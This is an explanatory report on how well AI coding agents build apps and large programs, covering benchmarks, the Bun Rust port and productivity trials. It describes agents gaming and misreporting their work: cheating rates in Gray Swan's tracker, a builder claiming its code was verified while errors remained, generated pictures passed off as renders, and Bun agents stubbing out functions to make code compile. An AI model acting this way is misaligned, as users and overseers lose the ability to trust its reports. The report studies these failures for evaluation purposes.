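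Commercial app builders' scores vary as much as models' scores do. AfterQuery, a company that makes AI training data, tested several products on App-Bench, giving each one prompt for each of six apps and allowing no human edits. The builder Orchids scored 76.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, scored 67.5%. Replit scored 35.1% and Lovable 25.8%, though both are popular with people who don't program.

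None of these scores reflects how an app looks. Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) tested appearance separately in UI-Bench, where experts made more than 4,000 comparisons between 300 websites from ten tools. Such comparisons can rank the tools without showing whether a customer would be happy with any of the sites. Apps that work better also don't necessarily look better. Krishnan found that apps by the Chinese models Qwen and GLM worked better than those by Gemini 2.5, but most had no visual styling.

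### Freelance projects and what a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests whether an agent's work is good enough to sell. It contains 240 projects that people had already completed, mostly for clients on the freelance site Upwork. The projects span 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects took a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, with means of 28.9 hours and $633.

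For each project, three human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. They agree 94.4% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists, but work could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. An agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which its work is judged at least as good as the professional's.

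Manus, the best agent in October 2025, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* sorts the failures into overlapping categories. Poor quality affected 45.6% of them, and incomplete work, such as videos that stopped early, affected 35.7%. Corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files were found in 17.6%, and 14.8% had inconsistencies, such as a house that changed shape between views. The few successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

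At Ngo's deadline two months later, the leading models were barely better, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 3.75%. The rate then rose quickly. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

Some of the increase may come from a better setup. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent acted as a demanding client, sending work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The budget rose from $30 per project in the first round to $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run.

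Fable 5 scores 75.3% on Vibe Code Bench, almost five times its automation rate. The comparison is rough, because Vibe Code Bench gives partial credit for an unfinished app, while a freelance project has to be acceptable as a whole. The freelance projects also involve a lot of visual work, which agents do less well than coding. They include some web apps, but Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end development (building the parts of an app that run on a server) because judges couldn't easily assess it. The index is therefore better evidence about paid digital work in general than about apps.

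It also has no results for the models of late 2026. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 professional tasks with verifiable outcomes, does include them. Gemini 4 Carbon leads, passing 45.9% of the tasks. Its average score is 77.4%, so here too an agent can often get most of a job right without finishing it.

On METR's software tasks, agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer. The Center for AI Safety found no such pattern among the freelance projects and concluded that a time horizon would not be a suitable measure for them. Agents finish some coding and digital art work in minutes when a person would need hours, but they can't transcribe music or test a fast-moving game, which a skilled person does quickly.

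### A bathroom from brief to verdict

In one project, a client who was redesigning a bathroom supplied a dozen files, including a scanned floor plan from the property register, photographs and measurements. The client wanted a clean floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts, and photorealistic renders. Renders are images that a program calculates from a 3D model, so they can show the room in its real proportions.

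GPT-5.5 submitted a floor plan, a 3D model and an attractive picture of a bathroom. But the model was malformed and had no surface materials, and the picture came from an image generator and was not based on the client's measurements. Fable 5 produced a more accurate floor plan and a more detailed model, but the Center for AI Safety did not think a client would accept its work either.

A judge has to open the 3D file and compare it with the picture to catch the fake. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge meant to make such checks, and calibrated it so that its total for four older models matched the human verdicts. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, it accepted 18.8% and people accepted 8.3%. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

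Vibe Code Bench also relies on an AI tester, so its results call for some caution. Clicking through a website is much easier than operating architecture software, so the tester is less likely to miss something. But Tran and colleagues compared the tester with people only on apps built by models from early 2026 or earlier, and newer models may make mistakes that are harder to notice.

### Cheating and false reports of success

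An agent can appear to have finished a job by passing off a generated picture as a render. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 50.9% and 62.8% of runs.

If an agent's benchmark score is the share of runs it passes, subtracting the share in which it cheats gives the minimum share it passed honestly. This assumes that every run with cheating counted as a pass. An agent that scores 80% and cheats in 0.8% of runs must have passed at least 79.2% honestly. If it cheats in 62.8% of runs, that minimum falls to 17.2%. The actual share could be much higher, since some attempts to cheat fail, and a benchmark's staff may find others and correct the score, as METR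 does.

Gray Swan's rates can't simply be subtracted from scores on other benchmarks, because how often an agent cheats depends on how easy and tempting cheating is. Detection is also imperfect. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an AI monitor to search its own test runs for actions that break the rules or go beyond the task. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases.

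An agent can cheat most easily when it can see or alter whatever decides its score, such as a file of tests. A tester who clicks through an app is harder to fool because they can see whether each button works. Some shortcuts would still get through, such as a checkout page that always reports a successful payment, which looks much like a real one in a browser. The instructions for Vibe Code Bench forbid agents from faking payments or emails.

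Agents also report success when they have failed to notice a fault. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026) follows the construction of a moderately complex app with Google's app builder, which ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash. The builder declared its code verified in every round, but errors kept turning up, some of them elementary. A person who wrote no code tested the app and complained in plain language, round after round, until it worked. The app would have stayed broken without someone to find the faults.

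The Center for AI Safety likewise found that agents are too optimistic about their own work, so it added the second agent as a critic. Better self-testing may partly explain the higher scores on app benchmarks, but a customer still can't rely on an agent's report that an app is finished.

### How much of a "whole app" the tests cover

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, just before Ngo's deadline. Of the 50 apps it built for Vibe Code Bench, 6 passed every test and 9 passed none. So by then a public model could turn a page of requirements into a complete, working app without human help, though it usually fell short. This is very direct evidence on the "code" part of Ngo's prediction. The results from December 2026 are far better.

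The tests cover design less fully. An agent on Vibe Code Bench chooses the screens, layout and database structure, but the request already lists the features. Tran and colleagues also told the agent which programming tools to use, partly because varied apps were hard to test. Krishnan adds that models had sometimes chosen tools they couldn't use properly.

The tests cover little of what "distribute" involves. The finished app has to start with a single command and appear at a local address on the test machine. Vals AI sets up the accounts and access keys in advance. An agent that passes has packaged its app well enough for someone else to run, which is part of releasing software, but it hasn't dealt with a hosting company or an app store, or found any users.

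Real users would also do things the tests don't cover. An app can pass every test on Vibe Code Bench and still let any member read another's private data, because Tran and colleagues did not test security. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) points out that agents now make many of the decisions about whom and what an app should trust, with little human review.

ViBench briefly tests maintenance. Models did better at adding a feature to a sound existing app than at building an app from scratch. But seven of the nine did worse when extending apps they had written themselves, and many more of the results failed completely. Small faults in the first version made the second harder to build. None of these benchmarks comes close to testing the dozens of changes a business might make to its app over several years.

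In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that even high scores on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index would not mean that AI could take over whole digital professions, because the projects are well defined and mostly self-contained. Freelancers often have to work out what a client wants when the client isn't sure what to ask for, and the index excludes projects that require talking to the client.

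## Large programs written by AI agents

The apps on Vibe Code Bench take an agent a few hours at most, but during 2026 several engineers kept teams of agents running for days or weeks on programs of 100,000 to a million lines. Four of them published accounts detailed enough to compare:

- Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had agents write a compiler for the language C. A compiler turns code into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini described the work in February in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*.
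- Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, had agents build a web browser called FastRender. Lin's account, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, came out in January.
- Jarred Sumner had agents translate Bun from the programming language Zig into another language, Rust, and told the story in July in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Sumner created Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a browser and gets 22 million downloads a month.
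- Stephen Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, had agents translate the software behind GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, from TypeScript into Rust. Toub's account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), followed in September.

| | C compiler | FastRender browser | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code written | 100,000 lines | Over 1 million lines | About 1 million lines, from 535,000 lines of Zig | Over 800,000 lines |
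| Time | 2 weeks | Almost a week | 11 days | 14.5 weeks |
| AI bill | Just under $20,000 | Not given | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Number of agents | 16 | Hundreds (2,000 by another account) | About 64 at the peak | 15 sessions for one component |
| What people did | Wrote the tests and the software that ran the agents | Designed the agents' roles and instructions | One engineer set up the work, watched it and read samples of the code | One engineer led the port, and teammates reviewed code and connected it to other software |
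| How they checked the result | Compiler test suites, real programs, comparison with an existing compiler | An AI judge after each round of work | Bun's existing tests, AI reviewers | Existing tests, human review |
| Known weaknesses | Produces slow code, needs another compiler for some steps | Errors in displaying pages | 19 new bugs, since fixed; 4% of the code bypasses Rust's memory checks | No person read all the code |

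The three known bills come to 15 to 20 cents per line of code, excluding engineers' pay. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that Toub also counted roughly three weeks of personal working time, and estimated that a whole team would have needed a year or two without agents.

### How agents moved Bun to Rust

Bun had a long history of crashes and memory leaks. Zig programmers have to write code to release each piece of memory, and it is easy to forget this or to do it twice. Rust can release memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of the remaining mistakes. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to switch to Rust. They could not have fixed bugs or added features during that time, so nobody would have done it by hand.

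Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 and spent the first three hours discussing with it how to express common Zig patterns in Rust. The model wrote up the conclusions as a guide. A group of agents then worked out how long the memory for every data field in the program had to last, and saved the answers in a table. The agents working on the translation used both documents. Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

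Four agents handled each file as a separate task. One wrote the Rust version, two reviewed it, and the last applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the new code, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer noticed that code the compiler had accepted would release memory while another library was still using it, and that the library would then release it again.

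The agents began interfering with each other within two minutes. They were sharing one copy of the program and using Git, the standard tool for recording changes to code. One agent ran a command that sets unfinished changes aside, another ran the command that brings them back, and then one ran a command that deletes them. Giving every agent its own copy would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned these commands and divided the work among four copies, with 16 agents on each. After that, agents saved only the files they had worked on.

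At the peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and at first none of the code worked. The Rust compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided up by component and file. Two reviewers again checked every fix. Sumner had asked for code that compiles, so some agents replaced the faulty functions with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

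The agents then used Bun's tests as their to-do list. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version without changes. On Linux there are 60,624 tests, which make almost 1.4 million checks. Agents ran about 100 test files at a time, saved the error from each failure and sent it through the same cycle of fixing and review. Two days after the first run on Bun's build servers, failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code into the main version of Bun on May 14, after confirming that every test passed on all six platforms and that the agents hadn't skipped any.

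Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and reading their output, and when something went wrong, usually changed their instructions and let them redo the work. *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), by a developer who supports the rewrite, praises this procedure and contrasts it with the fantasy that typing one request is enough.

Even this many tests missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one, mostly because similar-looking code behaves differently in the two languages. For example, Zig always runs the code inside a certain kind of check, but Rust removes it from the released program. One such check also updated a list of files, so a feature for reloading web pages worked for Bun's developers but failed for some users. In another case, a temporary number that an agent had left in the code cut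 the limit on file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

*Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites* (2026) calls the port a cautionary tale about what passing tests proves. It cites 13,365 blocks of code marked "unsafe", in which Rust does not fully check memory use, although better checking was the reason for the move. Sumner replies that these blocks contain about 4% of the code. Most are a single line that deals with a C or C++ library, and Sumner expects the number to fall. The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. Anthropic has used it to run its coding agent, Claude Code, since June. The programmer Simon Willison confirmed this in July by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside Claude Code. The agents produced a working replacement for a widely used program, but it still needed repairs after passing the tests.

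### The compiler, the browser and Copilot

Carlini's agents chose their own tasks. An agent claimed a task by putting a text file in a shared folder. If a second agent tried to claim the same task, Git forced the second agent to choose another. When an agent finished, a new session started with no memory of earlier sessions except the notes and progress files in the project. The agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions in two weeks, an average of less than three hours per session even if all 16 agents ran around the clock.

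Carlini put most of the human effort into the tests, which had to be almost perfect because the agents would otherwise solve the wrong problem. The system worked well as long as there were many unrelated failures to divide among the agents. But when they tried to compile the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, while the agents' compiler did the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to involve one of the files the agents' compiler had handled. This gave each agent different files to investigate.

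The finished compiler can build Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. It lacks a reliable assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, and it relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on PC processors. The programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimizations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but changes kept breaking features that already worked. The title of InfoQ's report, *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026), is a fair summary, since Carlini built nearly everything the agents used to check their code.

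Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who has led development of several major compilers, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner thinks that the design and long-term care of software matter more now that AI can write the code.

Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same job. Opus 4.5, released shortly before Ngo's deadline, was the first to write a compiler that passed large test suites, but it could not compile any large real program. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 wrote one that could.

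Cursor's agents also began by claiming their own tasks, but Lin found that this did not work with larger numbers. Agents held on to tasks for too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. When Lin changed the system so that agents did not have to wait for each other, they made small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems. Dividing the roles worked. Planners studied the program and created tasks, workers completed them, and a judge decided after each round whether to continue. Lin put the number of agents in the hundreds, while *FastRender*, a set of notes on the project, reports 2,000 running at once and more than 30,000 recorded changes.

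The browser worked, but not well. Willison tried it and, in a post that Conffab (2026) republished, described a mostly correct Google homepage with badly styled buttons, a huge plus sign near one of them and a garbled name on the tab. Earlier that month, Willison had predicted that someone would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029. He had expected the public test suites for web standards to make this much easier, but Lin's account doesn't describe using any tests.

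Toub took the slowest and most cautious approach, replacing Copilot's software one component at a time while GitHub kept releasing new versions to users. Sumner had replaced all of Bun's Zig code at once. Downie (2026) explains in *Making the migration affordable* that the port was made through 128 pull requests, proposed changes that a team can review before accepting. The existing tests ran against the new code throughout. Each agent session had its own copy of the program, so none could overwrite another's files. For the component that manages Copilot's sessions, Toub's main agent session delegated work to 15 others.

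In GitHub's benchmarks, the new version ran three to six times as fast in its standard setup. GitHub advertised the port as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other software. Nobody, including the reviewers, read all 800,000 lines.

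### What the agents had to work from

None of the agents had to find out what users wanted. Those working on Bun and Copilot had a complete program to copy and thousands of tests of how it should behave. Those writing the compiler had test suites, real programs to compile and GCC for comparison. Those writing the browser had the least to check their work against, though public standards specify how a browser should display a page.

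Engineer's Codex argues that this is why rewrites suit agents so well, because the old program serves as the specification. The weak point is behavior in the old program that nobody has documented or tested, which is consistent with the bugs that appeared in Bun. New products are harder because no test can settle how an interface should feel or whether a feature should exist.

OpenAI has shown that agents can also write a large program with no human-written code to start from. Three engineers used its Codex agent to produce about a million lines in five months. But people were much more involved than in the Bun project, where Sumner supervised agents that wrote a similar amount of code in 11 days. The OpenAI team merged about 1,500 pull requests, or roughly 100 per engineer each month.

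These projects are much larger and more complex than the apps in Ngo's prediction, which left out the most complex ones. A hairdresser's booking system, for example, is tiny next to Bun, but the hairdresser can't give the AI a program to copy or a test suite.

### Whether long projects are bundles of short ones

The sessions that produced the compiler lasted less than three hours on average, though a person would need many weeks or months to write a compiler. Cotra's explanation, written in March 2026 after the compiler and browser projects, was that very long projects may not be much harder than moderately long ones, because people can divide them up.

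Longer software projects tend to be easier to divide among workers. An hour-long search for the cause of one failed test is almost impossible to share, because each step depends on the last and requires having the whole problem in mind. Writing a simple game takes about a day and splits a little better, but the parts keep affecting each other. In a month-long project such as an online store, one person can write the checkout while another handles the inventory. Projects that take years nearly always consist of smaller pieces. Cotra compares them to an arithmetic test with a hundred questions, which is a hundred separate 30-second tasks.

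If this is true of most software, agents that could consistently complete tasks of perhaps 80 hours could handle a project of any size without becoming capable of longer ones. Some agents could act as managers and divide up the project, while others completed the pieces and kept records. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has suggested measuring a project's difficulty by how long a large team would take to finish it, because that depends partly on how well the work divides.

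Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work. Even on projects with careful task lists, people benefit a lot from an understanding of the whole that the lists do not capture. Dividing a six-month project so well that nobody needs this understanding might itself take two months. Cotra still expects the approach to work for a surprisingly large class of projects, because agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than people do.

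The four projects give some support to both sides. The Bun port did break down into 1,448 files and then into thousands of separate errors. But Sumner had chosen to keep Bun's existing architecture, so people had already done most of the hard work of dividing the program. When Sumner tried to split it into about 100 components that the compiler could process separately, many depended on each other in circles. Agents had to decide where that code belonged across the whole program before they could go back to fixing single files.

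The compiler fits Cotra's doubts better. The agents could not find a way to divide up the work on the Linux kernel, so Carlini had to supply one. Later, they often broke one part of the compiler while improving another, as one would expect of workers who understand only their own piece. Cursor's browser is the closest to a test of the whole idea, because AI planners divided up the work. They kept hundreds of agents busy for days, but the result was well short of a browser that people would want to use.

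METR does not count a bundle of separate short tasks as one long task, so it would count the Bun port as a much shorter task than the three years of engineering work it replaced. The port therefore does not show that an agent has a time horizon of years.

### Which projects get published

Sumner started the Bun port as a one-week trial and did not expect it to work. If it had failed, there might be no article about it. Nobody knows how many engineers have tried something similar and given up, so these four cases show what agents can do under good conditions but not how often such projects succeed.

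The builders also have a commercial interest in the results. Carlini and Sumner both used models made by their employer, Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells Copilot. Cursor turned the system behind its browser into a product, as it announced in *Expanding our long-running agents research preview*.

The code for the compiler, the browser and Bun is public, which let critics count the unsafe blocks in Bun and find the browser's display errors. But outsiders can't check how much attention the engineers gave the agents or how long the work would have taken by hand, so the reported time savings rest on the builders' own estimates.

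A developer of Ladybird, an independent browser, has less reason to promote AI tools. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the developer describes using Claude Code and Codex to move part of Ladybird's JavaScript engine to Rust. The work took about two weeks, compared with an estimated several months by hand, and produced 25,000 lines of code that gave exactly the same output as the old code. The developer steered the agents with hundreds of small requests and called the work "human-directed, not autonomous". The case supports the claim that agents save time on ports, but the program was far smaller and a person made many more of the decisions.

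*Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, by the software researcher Arie van Deursen, responds to a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". Van Deursen calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernize a system of several million lines in months, and he worries that executives in government and finance would love to believe it. The Bun port was faster than the advertised goal, but Bun's creator led the work and its tests made more than a million checks. An old government or banking system may have neither its creator in charge nor such extensive tests.

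## Trials and records from software workplaces

Researchers need comparable work done with and without AI to replace estimates like Sumner's and Toub's with measurements. METR has tried to arrange this in randomized trials. OpenAI and Anthropic have a different kind of evidence in the records of their own staff's daily work with agents.

People often confuse three measures in this evidence. A speedup compares how long people take with AI and without it. An unaided completion rate is the share of tasks that agents finish without human help. The AI share of code is the fraction of new code that AI writes. Suppose a developer's agent writes every line of a program, and the developer then spends as long getting the agent to correct it as writing it by hand would have taken. The AI share is 100%, the unaided completion rate is zero, and there is no speedup.

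### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The developers chose tasks from their own to-do lists and split large ones into pieces of an hour or two, which gave 246 tasks. METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. This should make the two groups of tasks about equally hard, so any large difference in completion time is probably due to AI. The trial ran from February to June 2025, and most participants used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

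Before starting, the developers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR also asked experts in economics and machine learning to predict the result. The table shows what the average answers imply for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
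| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

Experiments rarely test a forecast about AI so directly, and all three groups got even the direction of the effect wrong. The confidence interval for the measured result runs from 102 to 139 minutes, which only just excludes no effect. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence against the predicted savings than for a slowdown.

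The developers still thought afterwards that AI had saved them time, and their estimate was off by a factor of about 1.5. An error that large could account for all of a claimed one-third time saving, but it would make little difference to Sumner's claim for the Bun port, which implies a speedup of about 100 times.

The participants were working on code they knew well, so AI had less to contribute. METR had already found that maintainers finish tasks in their own code many times faster than contractors, so an agent that helps a newcomer may only slow a maintainer down. Code quality was another problem. When METR (2025) ran an agent on a small set of the trial's tasks, the agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review. A developer who starts from such code still has to bring it up to the project's standards.

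The tasks were not a random sample of the developers' work. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The participant also left out large, open-ended projects, where AI might have saved more time, because small, well-defined tasks suited the study better. The participant found it plausible that models from a few months earlier slowed developers down, but much less plausible that newer ones such as Claude Opus 4 would.

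### Why the follow-up was harder to interpret

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The other 47 came from more varied projects, including smaller and newer ones. The data cover more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories.

In results METR (2026) published in February, AI reduced the returning developers' time per task by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, though the estimate for the returning developers suggests that they had gone from losing time to saving it.

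METR considers the figures unreliable because developers had become more reluctant to work without AI. More of them refused to take part, since the trial would have required this for half their work. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were withholding some tasks for the same reason. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

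A developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. If AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to an hour each, the total falls from 100 hours to 73. But if the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, METR will measure no speedup.

METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more of the developers who disliked working without AI. Timing tasks had become harder too, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others said AI changed the quality of their work, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, so tasks done with and without AI did not always produce the same thing.

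METR concluded in February that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its raw figures were likely a lower bound. But it called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a speedup of about 20% after accounting for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions that deliberately favor large effects. The estimate is based on the largest effects among developers who stayed, so it could miss much larger gains among those who left.

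METR is considering several other study designs, all with drawbacks. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but the tasks would no longer be their real work. Assigning each developer to use AI either for everything or for nothing would also remove some of this selection, but even more people might refuse to join, and METR would need more developers to detect an effect.

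Company records avoid the problem of developers refusing to give up AI, because nobody has to. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data from Faros AI, a company that analyzes how engineering teams work. In May 2026 its panel covered 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. Individual developers were still getting more done, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output.

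These records have no control group, so some of the change may have other causes. But they do show extra work that developers overlook when they judge their own speed, because colleagues do much of the reviewing and repair. Someone who uses an agent to finish a feature in half the time may pass some of the work on to the rest of the team.

### How often agents finish tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has published two reports on its researchers' use of agents, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* in September 2026 and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates from the November report of how often agents completed research tasks without human intervention:

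| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents were completing the longer tasks more often than they had completed the shorter ones in March. They still failed to finish most tasks in either group without help, which fits Naam's argument that agents do much worse on real research work than METR's horizons suggest.

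The tasks came from researchers' ordinary work, so most had no ready-made automatic check. In the September report, OpenAI estimated success with an AI classifier that looked for evidence of how each task had turned out and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed and left out those with an uncertain outcome. It updated the method for the comparison between March and October.

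Leaving out uncertain cases can shift the result considerably. Suppose the classifier labels 37 of 100 tasks as successes, 43 as failures and 20 as uncertain. The reported success rate is 46% (37 of 80), but the true rate could be from 37% to 57%, depending on the uncertain 20. The human times are also estimates, unlike many of METR's.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may also have changed which tasks they give to agents. Even if the agents stayed the same, their success rate would rise if researchers learned which tasks agents do well, and fall if researchers became more ambitious. Comparing tasks of similar length removes only part of this effect, because some two-hour tasks are much harder for agents than others.

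Differences between kinds of work were even larger. EconoTimes reports that from August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at 25% of tasks that involved writing code that serves models (runs them to answer users' requests). Monitoring mostly requires noticing and reporting problems, while serving code has to work quickly and correctly for many users at once. A small business app doesn't need such demanding code, but the low figure suggests that an agent good at one software job may not be good at the rest.

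In September, OpenAI reported that researchers had intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the previous six months. Counting these successes as well as the unaided ones would therefore more than double the success rate for tasks of that length. People also did most of the planning. High-level planning made up a minimal part of the agents' output, and researchers still decided which ideas to pursue.

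A completion rate does not determine a speedup, because someone has to instruct the agent and find out whether it succeeded. Let s be the share of tasks that agents finish unaided, and c the time spent on instructions and checks, as a fraction of the time needed to do the task by hand. If failed attempts are worthless and all tasks are equally long, the total time compared with doing everything by hand is

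(1 − s) + c

Agents save time only if c, the share of a task's normal length spent on instructions and checks, is smaller than s, the completion rate. With s at 46%, a researcher who spends 10% on instructions and checks needs 64% of the original time, while one who spends 60% needs 114%. The same completion rate can therefore produce a large speedup or a slowdown like the one in METR's first trial. The formula is only a rough guide, because a failed attempt often leaves something useful and researchers can run several agents at once.

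OpenAI's researchers think coding agents are worth having. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices. When a survey asked researchers how much of their team's headcount they would hypothetically give up to keep frontier coding agents, the median answer was 40%. A team that would accept that cut must believe agents increase each remaining person's output by at least two thirds. METR's first trial is a reason to treat such beliefs with caution, though OpenAI's researchers have had much better agents than the trial's participants and far more practice with them.

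### Whether Anthropic improves its models faster

An AI company could save its staff a lot of time without producing better models any sooner. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that most, but not all, of the METR team agreed. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

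According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent more than eleven weeks on the estimate, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Its staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, hiring and AI use, but did not try the unreleased models.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's composite score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It included unreleased models, which, according to Brinsa, it could date by the day most employees got access to them. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

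The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later increase, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

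Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased internal models make a lasting change in the rate of progress more plausible.

METR also estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but by October 2026 METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. That figure is a judgment, and METR called it substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate would have risen by about 20% without AI.

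Employees gave much higher estimates of their own speedup. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure is accurate, the overall pace of progress could have only doubled, because writing an experiment faster doesn't shorten the training run. If staff work originally took up 55% of the time needed to improve a model and waiting for computers took up the rest, speeding up the staff work 12-fold would only double the overall pace.

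Some economists had argued that extra research labor would achieve little without a matching increase in compute. Davidson (2026) concludes in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling driven mostly by AI labor, with no speedup in compute growth, contradicts the strongest versions of that view. Compute could still become a bottleneck later.

Outsiders can't check METR's main conclusion because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it redacted such details because they could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

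METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no other payment, and it kept control of its conclusions. It disclosed that one team member was offered a job by Anthropic during the work and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's contribution. These facts make METR's judgment more credible but do not replace the evidence. A reader who disregards the hidden material has only a benchmark trend between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old pace.

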